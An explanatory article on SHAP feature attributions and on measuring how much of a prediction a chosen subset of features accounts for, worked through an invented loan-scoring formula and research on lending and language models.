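# Completeness of feature-attribution explanations: how much of a model's output a SHAP subset captures

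## What SHAP values are and why they add up

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features, such as a loan applicant's payment record, the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image. A feature's number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known attribution method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP is based on a rule for sharing joint winnings that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s.

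Attributions exist because many models are black boxes, whose computations are too complicated to follow. In a linear model, a reader can look up each feature's coefficient. But tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks carry out so many operations that nobody can work out a feature's role by examining the parameters (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). SHAP is a "post hoc" method because it explains a model after training, without changing it. It is also a local method, which explains one prediction, whereas global methods describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*). A SHAP list for one refused loan therefore accounts for that applicant's score, and another applicant would get a different list.

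The SHAP values for a prediction add up exactly to the gap between that prediction and a reference output, which is what the model returns when it has none of the applicant's details. The literature calls this efficiency, local accuracy or completeness; "the sum property" is a plainer name. A model may have a hundred features, but a chart or letter usually shows only the few with the largest SHAP values. The completeness of such a partial explanation is how much of the total the displayed features account for.

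### An invented loan applicant

Imagine a lender that scores applicants for risk and refuses anyone who scores above 50. The lender, the applicant and the formula are all invented:

f = 30 + 12x₁ + 9x₂ − 10x₃ + 3x₄ + 3x₅ + x₆ + 8x₅x₆

Each x is 1 if a fact is true of the applicant and 0 otherwise. In order, the facts are a missed payment, high credit use, long employment, a recent move, a short credit history and many recent credit applications. Long employment lowers the risk score, and the other facts raise it. The last term adds 8 points only when a short credit history and many recent applications are both true of the applicant.

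All six facts are true of this applicant, so the score is 56 and the lender refuses the loan. The reference is someone for whom none of them is true, and whose score is 30. SHAP divides the 26-point difference among the six features. The formula is short enough to understand without SHAP, but using it here lets a reader check every number by hand.

### The value function

Shapley's rule concerns players who earn something together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees choose to work. If S is the set of employees who work that day, v(S) is the profit they make. The problem is to decide what each employee deserves, given v(S) for every possible S.

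To treat a model as a game of this kind, we have to define its output when some features are absent. The lender's formula needs all six inputs. The simplest approach is to keep the applicant's values for the features in S and take the rest from the reference. The value function v(S) is then the model's output on that combined input. With S empty, v is 30. With only the missed payment in S, it is 42. It is also 42 with only the short history and the many applications (30 + 3 + 1 + 8). With all six features, it is 56.

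Other ways of filling in removed features are common, such as taking values from many rows of real data and averaging the outputs, and they can change which features rank highest. Removing features and observing the output is a much older technique than SHAP, and Covert and colleagues counted 26 explanation methods that rely on it.

### Marginal contributions, averaged over orders

A feature's marginal contribution to a set is the change in v when the feature joins that set. Each of the invented applicant's first four features contributes the same amount to every set. A missed payment, for example, always adds 12 points. The other two features affect each other's contributions. A short history adds 3 points without the many applications and 11 with them.

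This is enough to make the obvious ways of assigning credit give the wrong total. Adding each feature by itself to the reference gives six contributions that sum to 18, which is 8 too few, because the joint term needs both of its features. Removing each feature in turn from the full application gives a sum of 34, which is 8 too many, because removing either of those two features eliminates the whole joint term, so both get credit for all of it.

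Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in score when it is added. In numbered order, the score runs 30, 42, 51, 41, 44, 47, 56, and the credits are 12, 9, −10, 3, 3 and 9. In reverse order, the score runs 30, 31, 42, 45, 35, 44, 56, so the short history gets 11 points instead of 3 and the many applications get 1 instead of 9. Since the choice of order is arbitrary, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders (720 for six features). The short history is added before the many applications in exactly half of them, so its value is 7, the average of 3 and 11. The many applications get 5, the average of 9 and 1.

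| Feature | Added alone to the reference | Taken away from the full application | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ Missed payment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| x₂ High credit use | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x₃ Long employment | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| x₄ Recent move | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₅ Short credit history | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| x₆ Many recent applications | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum | 18 | 34 | 26 |

Going through every order is wasteful, because a feature's credit depends only on which features came before it and not on how they were arranged. Grouping the orders by that set gives the usual formula. For a model with d features, the value of feature i is

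φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution. The left-hand one is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features ahead of i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind it, out of d! orders in all. With six features, the empty set has weight 1/6 and each particular pair 1/60. For the short credit history, the sixteen sets that contain the many applications have a combined weight of one half, which gives 7 again.

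### The axioms

Shapley derived the rule from four requirements, listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Efficiency, the sum property, requires the values to add up to v for the full set. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither. The null-player or dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires the values for a sum of two games to be the sums of the values for each game. Shapley also took v to be zero for the empty set. A risk score starts at 30 instead, but subtracting 30 from every v(S) leaves all the marginal contributions unchanged, so the values are the same and add up to the gap of 26.

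Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four requirements. Sarpong and Commey sketch the reason. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside T get 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 1/|T| each. Additivity then determines the values for every other game. The lender's formula already has this form, with six one-player games weighted 12, 9, −10, 3, 3 and 1, and a two-player game weighted 8. The last two features split that 8 equally, which raises their values from 3 and 1 to 7 and 5, so there is no need to list the orderings.

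### Why the sum comes out

The proof of the sum property is short. Take one order and let Sₖ be the set of the first k features to arrive:

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(S_d) − v(S_{d−1})] = v(S_d) − v(S₀) = f(applicant) − f(reference)

Every order has this same total, so the average over orders has it too.

In the first line, each intermediate v appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In the applicant's first order, the scores 42, 51, 41, 44 and 47 all cancel, leaving 56 − 30.

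The argument does not require the orders to have equal weight. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) stress that any probability distribution over orders produces attributions with the right sum, even one that puts all the weight on a single order. The list 12, 9, −10, 3, 3, 9 adds up to 26, as the Shapley list does. The argument also holds for any v that has the right values for the empty and the full set. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the axioms bear only on how to combine the values of v, and that the choice of v matters more. They still regard the sum as the one indispensable axiom, because it ties the attributions to the number being explained. Both points seem right. The sum property makes it meaningful to speak of a feature's share of the total, but it is too easy to satisfy to be evidence that the shares are good.

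The cancellation requires v(S) to be the same number both times it appears. Language models normally don't meet this condition because they choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that if the program reruns the model each time the formula calls for v(S), the two copies may not cancel and the sum property is not guaranteed. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the property. The SHAP values then add up to the difference between two stored answers, and another run could store different ones.

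### What Lundberg and Lee added

Shapley values were used to explain predictions before the name SHAP existed. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who divided the difference between a classifier's prediction and its expected output among the feature values and proposed a sampling method to reduce the computation. Covert and colleagues list versions of that work from 2009 and 2010.

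Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods had a common form. Each approximates the model near one input by a sum of a constant and one number for every feature that is present. The six include LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then argued that the Shapley value is the only method of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's output for that input. Missingness means that features absent from the input get zero. Consistency means that a feature's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set of other features. Any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

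The theorem needs symmetry as a separate property. Lundberg and Lee held that consistency already implies symmetry, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, disproves this with a rule that removes features in one fixed order. When two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the rule gives them 2 and 1, although they are interchangeable, and it still has all three of the theorem's properties. Lundberg and Lee's printed formula is also wrong, because its weights belong to a sum over sets without feature i while its differences belong to sets with it. In van Batenburg's test case, the resulting values add up to 1 instead of 2. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) print the standard formula in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

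Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in short stories, to test whether the theory matched intuition. In one story, three men score 5, 4 and 0 and together earn $5, an amount set by the best score. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The two stories had 30 and 52 participants and at most three inputs each, so they support the rule as a way of dividing a prize but are weak evidence about models with hundreds of features.

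### Computing the values

The formula uses v(S) for every subset, and d features have 2^d subsets. Exact calculation takes 64 model runs for the invented applicant, about a million for twenty features, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. If the reference is a dataset of a thousand rows, each v(S) takes a thousand runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

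The general way round this is to sample some orders at random, walk through each as above and average the credits. Because the credits from each order add up exactly, so do the averages, even when they are poor estimates. A lender that sampled only the first order above would report 9 points for the many applications instead of the correct 5, but its total would still be 26. Chen and colleagues note that some other sampling methods lack this guarantee, and that users can restore the sum by spreading the discrepancy evenly over all features. A correct total does not show that the individual numbers are accurate in either case.

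Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a sum, made up of a constant plus one number per feature, to the results. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight; with six features, a single-feature subset counts six times as much as one with three. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly, which guarantees the sum property. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting on all subsets gives the Shapley values. With a sample of subsets, the estimates approach those values as the sample grows, but *Shapley Values* (2025) answers an open question by showing that they are not strictly unbiased.

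Sampling each order together with its reverse helps. Averaging the applicant's first order with its reverse gives exactly 12, 9, −10, 3, 7 and 5, because reversing an order swaps which feature comes first in every pair, and this formula has no term with more than two features. Chen and colleagues tested the equivalent method for KernelSHAP, which matches each sampled subset with its complement, and it converged fastest on models with 10 and 79 features. On a model with 280, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better. The newest estimators fit a richer stand-in for the model and compute the stand-in's exact Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) ranks this approach among the most effective, but notes that a simple version can converge to wrong values, however many times the model is run, if the stand-in has the wrong form.

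Some models allow exact SHAP values to be computed without exponential running time. For a linear model, a feature's value is its coefficient times its difference from the reference, as with the applicant's first four features. Trees are the important case in practice. The output of a tree ensemble is a sum over trees, so by additivity each tree can be explained separately, and each leaf's contribution depends only on the features along the path to it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's Tree SHAP sends all subsets down a tree at once. At a split on a feature that the subset contains, the subset follows the applicant's branch; at a split on an absent feature, it divides between both branches in proportion to the training data. The algorithm records what fraction of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on subset size. The running time then grows with the square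 of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. The 2018 paper reports a time of 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

Computation has become much faster since then. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes an algorithm that processed 3 million rows with 127 features, against a reference set of 5 million rows, in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

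For models like lenders' spreadsheets and tree ensembles, a complete and exact list of SHAP values takes little computation to produce, and the list always adds up. The invented applicant's list accounts for all 26 points between 30 and 56 unless someone leaves features out.

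## How the share captured by a subset is measured

Suppose the lender's refusal letter gives only two reasons, the missed payment and the high credit use. Their SHAP values are 12 and 9, so together they account for 21 of the 26 points between the reference score and the applicant's score, or 81%. The 26 points are a net figure, because long employment lowered the score by 10. If the lender divides by the 36 points that raised the score, the same two features account for 58%. If it divides by 46, the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, they account for 46%. All three calculations are correct, and researchers use each of them.

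### What "completeness" refers to

In attribution theory, completeness usually means the sum property. Many authors require it to hold for every possible baseline, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) requires it only for one chosen baseline.

Completeness in this sense is a property that an attribution method either has or lacks. The word's other main meaning is how much of a list a subset covers, so the two-reason letter is 81%, 58% or 46% complete. The two meanings are easy to confuse. A lender can truthfully say that it uses a complete attribution method and still send a letter that covers less than half of the contributions.

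Two rarer uses of "completeness" come from work on evaluating explanations. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier by hand so that they knew the true contribution of every pixel. Their completeness score is the accuracy of an explanation over the pixels that mattered. A catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses the word for whether an explanation is enough to recover the model's output, as in a 2020 test by Yeh and colleagues that trains a second model to reconstruct the first one's internal activity from the explanation. "Subset share" is a clearer name for the part of the total that a chosen group of features holds.

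### Net, positive and absolute totals

Let φᵢ be the SHAP value of feature i, and S the set of features on the list. The three versions of the share are

net share = Σ_S φᵢ ÷ Σ φᵢ

positive share = Σ_S max(φᵢ, 0) ÷ Σ max(φᵢ, 0)

absolute share = Σ_S |φᵢ| ÷ Σ |φᵢ|

where Σ_S adds up the features on the list and Σ adds up all the features. For the invented applicant, whose SHAP values are 12, 9, −10, 3, 7 and 5, the denominators are 26, 36 and 46.

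| Features on the list | Net share | Positive share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ (missed payment, high credit use) | 81% | 58% | 46% |
| x₁ and x₃ (missed payment, long employment) | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ (missed payment, high credit use, short history, many applications) | 127% | 92% | 72% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The missed payment and the long employment have the two largest contributions by size, so most charts would put them at the top. Their net share is only 8% because 12 and −10 nearly cancel. A reader who saw only that figure would think the list had left out almost everything, although no other pair of features has a higher absolute share.

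The 127% is correct because the net shares of the listed and omitted features always add up to 100%. Here the omitted features are long employment, at −10 points, and the recent move, at 3. They total −7 points, or −27% of the gap. A net share above 100% means that the omitted features, taken together, moved the output in the opposite direction from the listed ones.

Adding features one at a time, from the highest SHAP value to the lowest, gives net shares of 46%, 81%, 108%, 127%, 138% and 100%. The net share exceeds 100% after three of the six features and falls only when the last one, long employment, is added. The positive and absolute shares never fall as features are added, and they stay between 0 and 100%. For a prediction below the reference, such as an approved applicant's score, the natural counterpart of the positive total is the sum of the negative attributions.

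A net share becomes useless when the contributions almost cancel. If long employment subtracted 35 points instead of 10, the score would be 31, one point above the reference, and the missed payment would have a net share of 1,200% but an absolute share of 17%. If long employment subtracted 36 points, the net total would be zero and the net share would be undefined.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) contains a remedy for this. The paper's method passes credit backwards through a neural network, dividing each component's credit among the components that feed it. Because the method divides again at every step, one tiny denominator can inflate all the scores further back. The remedy is a minimum size for the denominator:

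denominator = sign of the net total × max(|net total|, β × absolute total)

with β set to 0.8. For the applicant, 0.8 × 46 is 36.8, which is more than 26, so the minimum applies. The letter's two features then hold 57%, and no list can hold more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 125%. The drawback is that the six shares now add up to 71%.

The cancellation ratio measures how far apart the net and absolute totals are. *AtP* (2024), a paper on finding which components of a language model cause a given behaviour, defines it as one minus the ratio of the net total's size to the absolute total. It is 0 when every contribution has the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. The paper applies it to one component's effects across many prompts, but the formula also works for the features of one prediction. For the applicant it is 1 − 26/46, or 43%.

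The ratio also converts one share into the other. If the list and the full set of features both have a positive sum, then

net share = absolute share × (1 − c_S) ÷ (1 − c)

where c_S is the cancellation ratio within the list and c is the ratio for all the features. The letter's two features have the same sign, so c_S is zero and their 46% becomes 46% ÷ 0.565, or 81%. For the missed payment and long employment, c_S is 91%, which turns 48% into 8%. So cancellation within a list lowers its net share, while cancellation across the whole set raises it.

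None of the three totals reflects cancellation within a single SHAP value. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives an example with two edits to a language model's prompt. Each edit raises the output by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value, the average over both orders, is zero. All three totals are then zero and the share is undefined, although each edit affects the output. Averaging the absolute changes instead would give each edit a value of 2, but those values would no longer add up to the gap.

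The choice of denominator should depend on what someone wants to know. The net share is how much of the gap between the prediction and the reference the listed features account for. The positive share is how much of the total contribution toward refusal they account for, which suits a letter that gives only adverse facts. The absolute share is how much of the total contribution in both directions they account for. The net share is the easiest to misread, so anyone who quotes it should also give the cancellation ratio. None of the three shows whether the model would give a similar score from the listed features alone, which has to be tested by experiment.

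### How concentrated the contributions are

People also use shares to describe how evenly a model's contributions are spread across features. The top-k share is the absolute share of the k largest contributions. For the applicant, it is 26%, 48%, 67%, 83%, 93% and 100% for k from one to six. A related measure is the number of features needed to reach a threshold, usually 80% or 90%. For the applicant, four features reach 80% of the absolute total and five reach 90%. Either threshold takes four features on the positive total. On the net total, two features reach 80% and three reach 90%.

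A top-k share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of features. If all six features contributed equally, any two would hold 33% of the total, so 48% for the top two is a mild concentration. If the top two of a thousand features held 48%, the concentration would be extreme.

Two common measures avoid the need for an arbitrary threshold. Both use each feature's absolute share, pᵢ = |φᵢ| ÷ Σ |φᵢ|. The first is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one feature has the entire share and highest when all shares are equal. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of features. For the applicant, H is 2.46 and the effective number is 5.5, close to the maximum of 6, so the contributions are spread almost evenly. The second is the L1/L2 ratio, the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, for a single feature,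 to √6, or 2.45, and here it is 46 ÷ 20.2, or 2.28. Its square is another effective number, 5.2, which is lower than 5.5 because squaring gives large contributions more weight. Neither measure depends on the signs of the contributions.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, used several of these measures on one model. More than 2,000 people rated video clips of motorway driving for danger. The researchers inferred from the ratings how perceived risk changed during each event, and trained a neural network to predict it from measurements of the vehicles' motion. They then calculated the absolute SHAP shares at each moment to test whether the network relies on fewer cues when perceived risk is high. They found only a slight tendency to do so. The largest cue's share rose by about one percentage point for each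 point of risk, and entropy fell a little overall, but it rose with risk in 16 of the 27 events in which the car ahead braked hard.

He and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they added up shares by group. They separated cues that signal a developing conflict, such as the braking needed to avoid a collision, from cues that describe stability, such as speed and spacing. At a medium level of risk, the conflict cues made up 43% of the absolute total while the risk was steady and 58% while it was rising. A group share like this is a subset share, but the researcher chooses the subset for its meaning rather than its size.

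### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

The choice of denominator matters far more inside a language model than in the loan example. Oskin (2026) asked in *Through the Looking Glass* how many of a transformer's internal components are needed to account for one predicted word. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit and predicts the token with the highest logit.

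Oskin's components are single units in the network's feed-forward layers and single channels of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. Apart from a portion that comes straight from the input, the logit is an exact sum of one signed number per component. These numbers are not SHAP values, but they have the sum property, so the same three shares apply. He trained a small model on the design of GPT-2, with 46,080 components, and took 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. For each prediction he counted the components needed to reach 90% of the total. The medians were:

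| Denominator | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net total | 53 |
| Positive total | 11,974 |
| Absolute total | 23,971 |

So capturing 90% of the same prediction takes about a thousandth of the model when measured against the net total, a quarter against the positive total, and half against the absolute total. These fractions differ so much because the contributions cancel far more than in the loan example. In this model, the contributions that lower the chosen token's logit typically add up to about 20 times the net total, so those that raise it must add up to about 21 times the net total, and the absolute total is about 41 times the net total. The 53 components that make up 90% of the net total therefore make up only about 4% of the positive total and 2% of the absolute total. Across the 18 models that Oskin measured, the median size of the opposing contributions was seven times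 the net total.

Oskin argues for using the net count. In his account, a model produces its answer by writing it directly onto the output, and most of the large contributions that cancel are a side effect of the architecture, which has to carry information from layer to layer and keep it organised. He argues that dividing by the absolute total counts these contributions as part of the answer. He claims only that the work of the other 46,000 components isn't specific to the token the model is about to produce, not that they do nothing.

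He tested whether the net total hides components that specifically suppress a rival token. For each model, he found a hundred pairs of places in a text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. Removing eight components that favoured the predicted token changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of the pairs. Removing the eight that most lowered the rival token's logit made the model predict the rival in only 8 to 26%, and would have done the same for any other token. The rival's net total was nearly always positive, so it lost because the predicted token's total was higher. This is good evidence that the opposing contributions are not directed against a particular word.

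He also compared two ways of ranking components. When he removed the 16 components with the highest signed contributions, the chosen token's logit fell by 5.1 times as much as the other tokens' logits changed on average. When he removed the 16 largest by absolute size, the ratio was 2.9, because that list includes components that lower the logit, and removing them can raise it. This supports ranking components by signed value, but it doesn't show whether 53 or 11,974 is the better count, because the same ranking can be used when counting against the positive total.

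The net count is also less informative than it looks. Oskin notes that it hardly depends on the threshold, since reaching 80% of the net total takes about three quarters as many components as reaching 90%, and reaching 99% takes only 16 to 25% more. But a ranking by signed value was bound to reach the net total early, just as the applicant's running share passed 100% at the third feature. Past the 53rd component, the running share would climb to around 2,100% before the negative contributions brought it back to 100%. The 54th component may contribute nearly as much as the 53rd, and is left out only because the sum has already reached the total. Fifty-three is the smallest number of contributions that matches the net total. Whether those components are the ones that matter depends on the effect of removing or isolating them, which Oskin measured separately.

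How far the argument for the net total applies to other models depends on what the opposing contributions are. In Oskin's networks they are mostly by-products of the networks' internal workings, but in the loan score the opposing contribution is the applicant's long employment, which counted in their favour. Leaving it out of the total would hide a real part of the decision.

### Shares in a lending model and a language model

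In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) measured subset shares for a model that predicts loan defaults. They combined five models trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and computed SHAP values for 100 applicants from the test data. The five features with the highest average absolute SHAP values account for 67.4% of the total across all 17 features, and it takes eight features to reach 80%. An earlier draft gave the top-five share as "almost 75%", which they corrected after recomputing it from the stored SHAP values.

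Pratama and Tseng call this attribution diffuse, and the top five features do leave out a third of the total. But an even split across 17 features would give any five of them only 29%, so the model relies on some features much more than others. The count of 17 depends partly on how the data were encoded. Each loan application has eleven facts, but the model needs numeric inputs, so the researchers turned loan purpose into five yes-or-no columns and home ownership into three. Counting each fact once would change both the top-five share and the number of features needed to reach 80%.

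In their system, a small language model writes an explanation of each decision. To keep the prompt short, the system gives the model only the four top-ranked features. On average, those four account for 72.3% of an applicant's absolute total, so the prompt leaves out more than a quarter of it.

Researchers who study the inside of language models also select a subset of features by attribution. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could remove a model's demographic stereotypes without damaging its ability to recognise demographic groups. They applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma-2-9B, re-expressing each layer's activity as a large set of features that are often easier to interpret. They gave each feature an attribution for the model's answer and kept the 100 features per layer with the largest absolute attributions.

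To justify stopping at 100, they plotted the top-k share for each layer as k increased. In most layers, the top 100 held 75 to 85% of the layer's absolute total, and raising k to 200 typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points. In the earliest layer, the top 100 held about 30%, so the cutoff missed most of that layer's total. Each percentage is a share of one layer's total, so a layer with a high share may still contribute little to the answer.

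### One person against the average

Pratama and Tseng report that four features hold 72.3% of an applicant's total, but five hold only 67.4% of the model's. The figures differ because the averaging differs. For the 67.4%, they average each feature's absolute SHAP value over all the applicants and then find the top five, so the same five features apply to everyone. For the 72.3%, each applicant has their own top four. The median applicant needs six features to reach 80%, compared with eight when the values are averaged first.

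The same thing happens in any model where different people have different top features. A second applicant to the invented lender might have only two of the features, the short credit history and the many recent applications, with SHAP values of 7 and 5. Those two features hold 100% of that applicant's total, while the first applicant's top two hold 48%. Averaging the absolute values over both people gives 6, 4.5, 5, 1.5, 7 and 5. The top two are now the short history and the missed payment, with 13 out of 29, or 45%, which is lower than the figure for either person.

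The global top-k share is at most the average of the local top-k shares when each person is weighted by the sum of their absolute contributions. This is because each person's k largest absolute contributions add up to at least as much as those of any fixed set of k features, and summing over people preserves the inequality. The global share therefore tends to understate how much a short list can capture for an individual when the list is chosen for that individual.

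A global ranking can also mislead about how many people a feature matters for. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. Yet capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital gain's average is high because it has a very large effect on a few people.

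Okeson and colleagues compared the average with other summaries, including how often a feature is in someone's top three and its range, the gap between its highest and lowest SHAP values. Capital loss ranked eighth by average and second by range because of a few extreme values in the data. All ten machine-learning developers they interviewed at the start of the project used the average ranking somewhere in their work, so a feature that is decisive for a small group can easily go unnoticed. A lender that picked its reasons from such a ranking would give many applicants reasons that had little to do with their own scores.

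### The row for "other features"

Charts of SHAP values usually have a fixed number of rows. The *waterfall plot*, a standard chart in the SHAP software package, starts at the average prediction and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the prediction being explained. According to the SHAP documentation, the chart sorts features by the size of their SHAP values and groups the smallest in a single bottom row, with a default limit of ten rows. In one of the documentation's examples, the model has twelve features, so the chart shows nine separately and combines the last three.

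The final row has to be the signed sum of the features it combines, or the bars would not end at the prediction. With a limit of four rows, the invented applicant's chart would show the missed payment at 12, long employment at −10, high credit use at 9 and "3 other features" at 15. The combined row would be the longest on the chart, which can happen because the limit applies to the number of rows, not the share they cover.

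A reader can calculate a net share from this chart by adding up the three named features, which account for 11 of the 26 points, or 42%. Their absolute share is 67%, because the other three features account for 15 of the 46 points. The reader could calculate that here too, because all three hidden features raised the score, but this isn't possible in general. If two hidden features contributed 8 and −8, the final row would be zero and the chart would appear to have left nothing out.

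For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble library, the SHAP package explains log-odds by default, not probabilities. Log-odds are a rescaled form of probability, but equal steps in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. A feature that accounts for 40% of the gap between the prediction and the baseline in log-odds may therefore not account for 40% of it in probability, so a report needs to give the scale as well as the denominator for any percentage.

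### Why a share comes out low

A list of the right features can hold a low share, and so look incomplete, because it omits many small contributions. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* illustrates this with four product attributes and 45 incidental features of a prompt. If all 49 contributions are the same size, the four attributes hold 4/49 of the absolute total, or 8%. If each attribute's contribution is ten times as large as each incidental feature's, the four still hold only 40/85, or 47%.

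Cancellation lowers the net share when listed features have opposite signs, as with the missed payment and long employment, whose net share is 8%. Opposing features left off the list lower the absolute share because they add to the total. If long employment were excluded from the applicant's absolute total, the letter's two reasons would make up 58% of it instead of 46%.

The third cause is that someone chose the listed features for reasons other than the size of their contributions. If the lender's letter named only the recent move and the many recent applications, it would cover 8 of the 46 points, or 17%. The best two features would cover 48%. Choosing them would add about 30 percentage points, but no list of two could cover the remaining 52%. Comparing a list's share with the top-k share for the same number of features separates poor selection from a model that spreads its contributions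 widely.

Even a carefully chosen list can capture a small share if it follows a global ranking, leaves out features that lowered the score, or comes from another attribution method. In Pratama and Tseng's lending model, the feature that LIME ranks first overall comes eleventh by SHAP, so a short list of one method's top features can have a small share under the other. Duplicate columns can also lower a list's share, because SHAP divides the credit for one fact among them and the list may show only one.

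## Whether the subset alone reproduces the prediction

The two reasons in the lender's letter account for 46% of the applicant's total absolute attribution. Checking whether those reasons alone would have led to a refusal requires another run of the model. With the other four facts set to their reference values, the score v(S) is 51, so the lender would still refuse the loan, by one point.

### The completeness gap

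The rise from 30 to 51 matches the 21 points that SHAP credits to the two features. This agreement breaks down if the letter also mentions the short credit history. The three SHAP values add up to 28, but the score from those three facts alone is 54, a rise of only 24. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness*, a paper for the 2025 ICCV conference on computer vision, call this kind of difference the completeness gap. For a subset S,

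gap(S) = Σ_S φᵢ − [v(S) − v(∅)]

where ∅ is the empty set, so v(∅) is the reference score of 30. Here the gap is 28 − 24, or 4 points. Haddad and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only reverses the sign.

The sum property makes the gap zero for the full set of features, but it doesn't limit the gap for smaller sets. Half of the applicant's 64 subsets have a gap of 4. These subsets contain either the short history or the many applications but not both, and the SHAP value of each includes half of a joint effect that needs both features. A reader who sees 12, 9 and 7 in a letter and concludes that those three facts were worth 28 points overestimates what they do by themselves.

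### Keeping the subset and taking it away

Sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when the model receives only the subset. The removal effect, which the literature calls comprehensiveness, is how much the output changes when the model receives everything except the subset. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the usual formulas for a classifier:

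sufficiency score = f(full input) − f(subset only)

removal effect = f(full input) − f(all but the subset)

where f is the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. A good subset has a low sufficiency score and a high removal effect. Because both depend on the size of the subset, Hase and colleagues average them over several sizes, keeping or removing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in a text.

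The same subtraction works on a risk score. For the letter's two reasons, the sufficiency score is 56 − 51 = 5, and the removal effect is 56 − 35 = 21.

| Features in the subset | Absolute share | Sum of SHAP values | Score from the subset alone | Score without the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ (missed payment, high credit use) | 46% | 21 | 51 (refuse) | 35 |
| x₁ and x₃ (missed payment, long employment) | 48% | 2 | 32 (approve) | 54 |
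| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 67% | 11 | 41 (approve) | 45 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₅ (short history added) | 61% | 28 | 54 (refuse) | 24 |
| x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ (many applications added) | 72% | 33 | 63 (refuse) | 23 |

Adding long employment raises the letter's absolute share from 46% to 67%, but the score from the listed facts falls to 41 and the refusal becomes an approval. The longer list describes the decision more fully, since employment did count in the applicant's favour, but no longer reproduces it. The pair with the highest absolute share scores even lower, at 32.

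When the gap is zero, v(S) is the reference score plus the subset's SHAP values, so a net share of 81% of 26 points means a score of 51. In a model whose features all act independently, the net share therefore carries the same information as the subset's own score. The absolute share doesn't carry that information, because it counts long employment's 10 points as coverage although they lower the score.

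The test for reproducing the prediction depends on whether the output is the score or the decision. The four-feature subset gives 63, which is 7 points from the true score, while the two-feature subset is only 5 points away. But the four-feature subset clears the cutoff by 13 points, and the two-feature subset clears it by only one.

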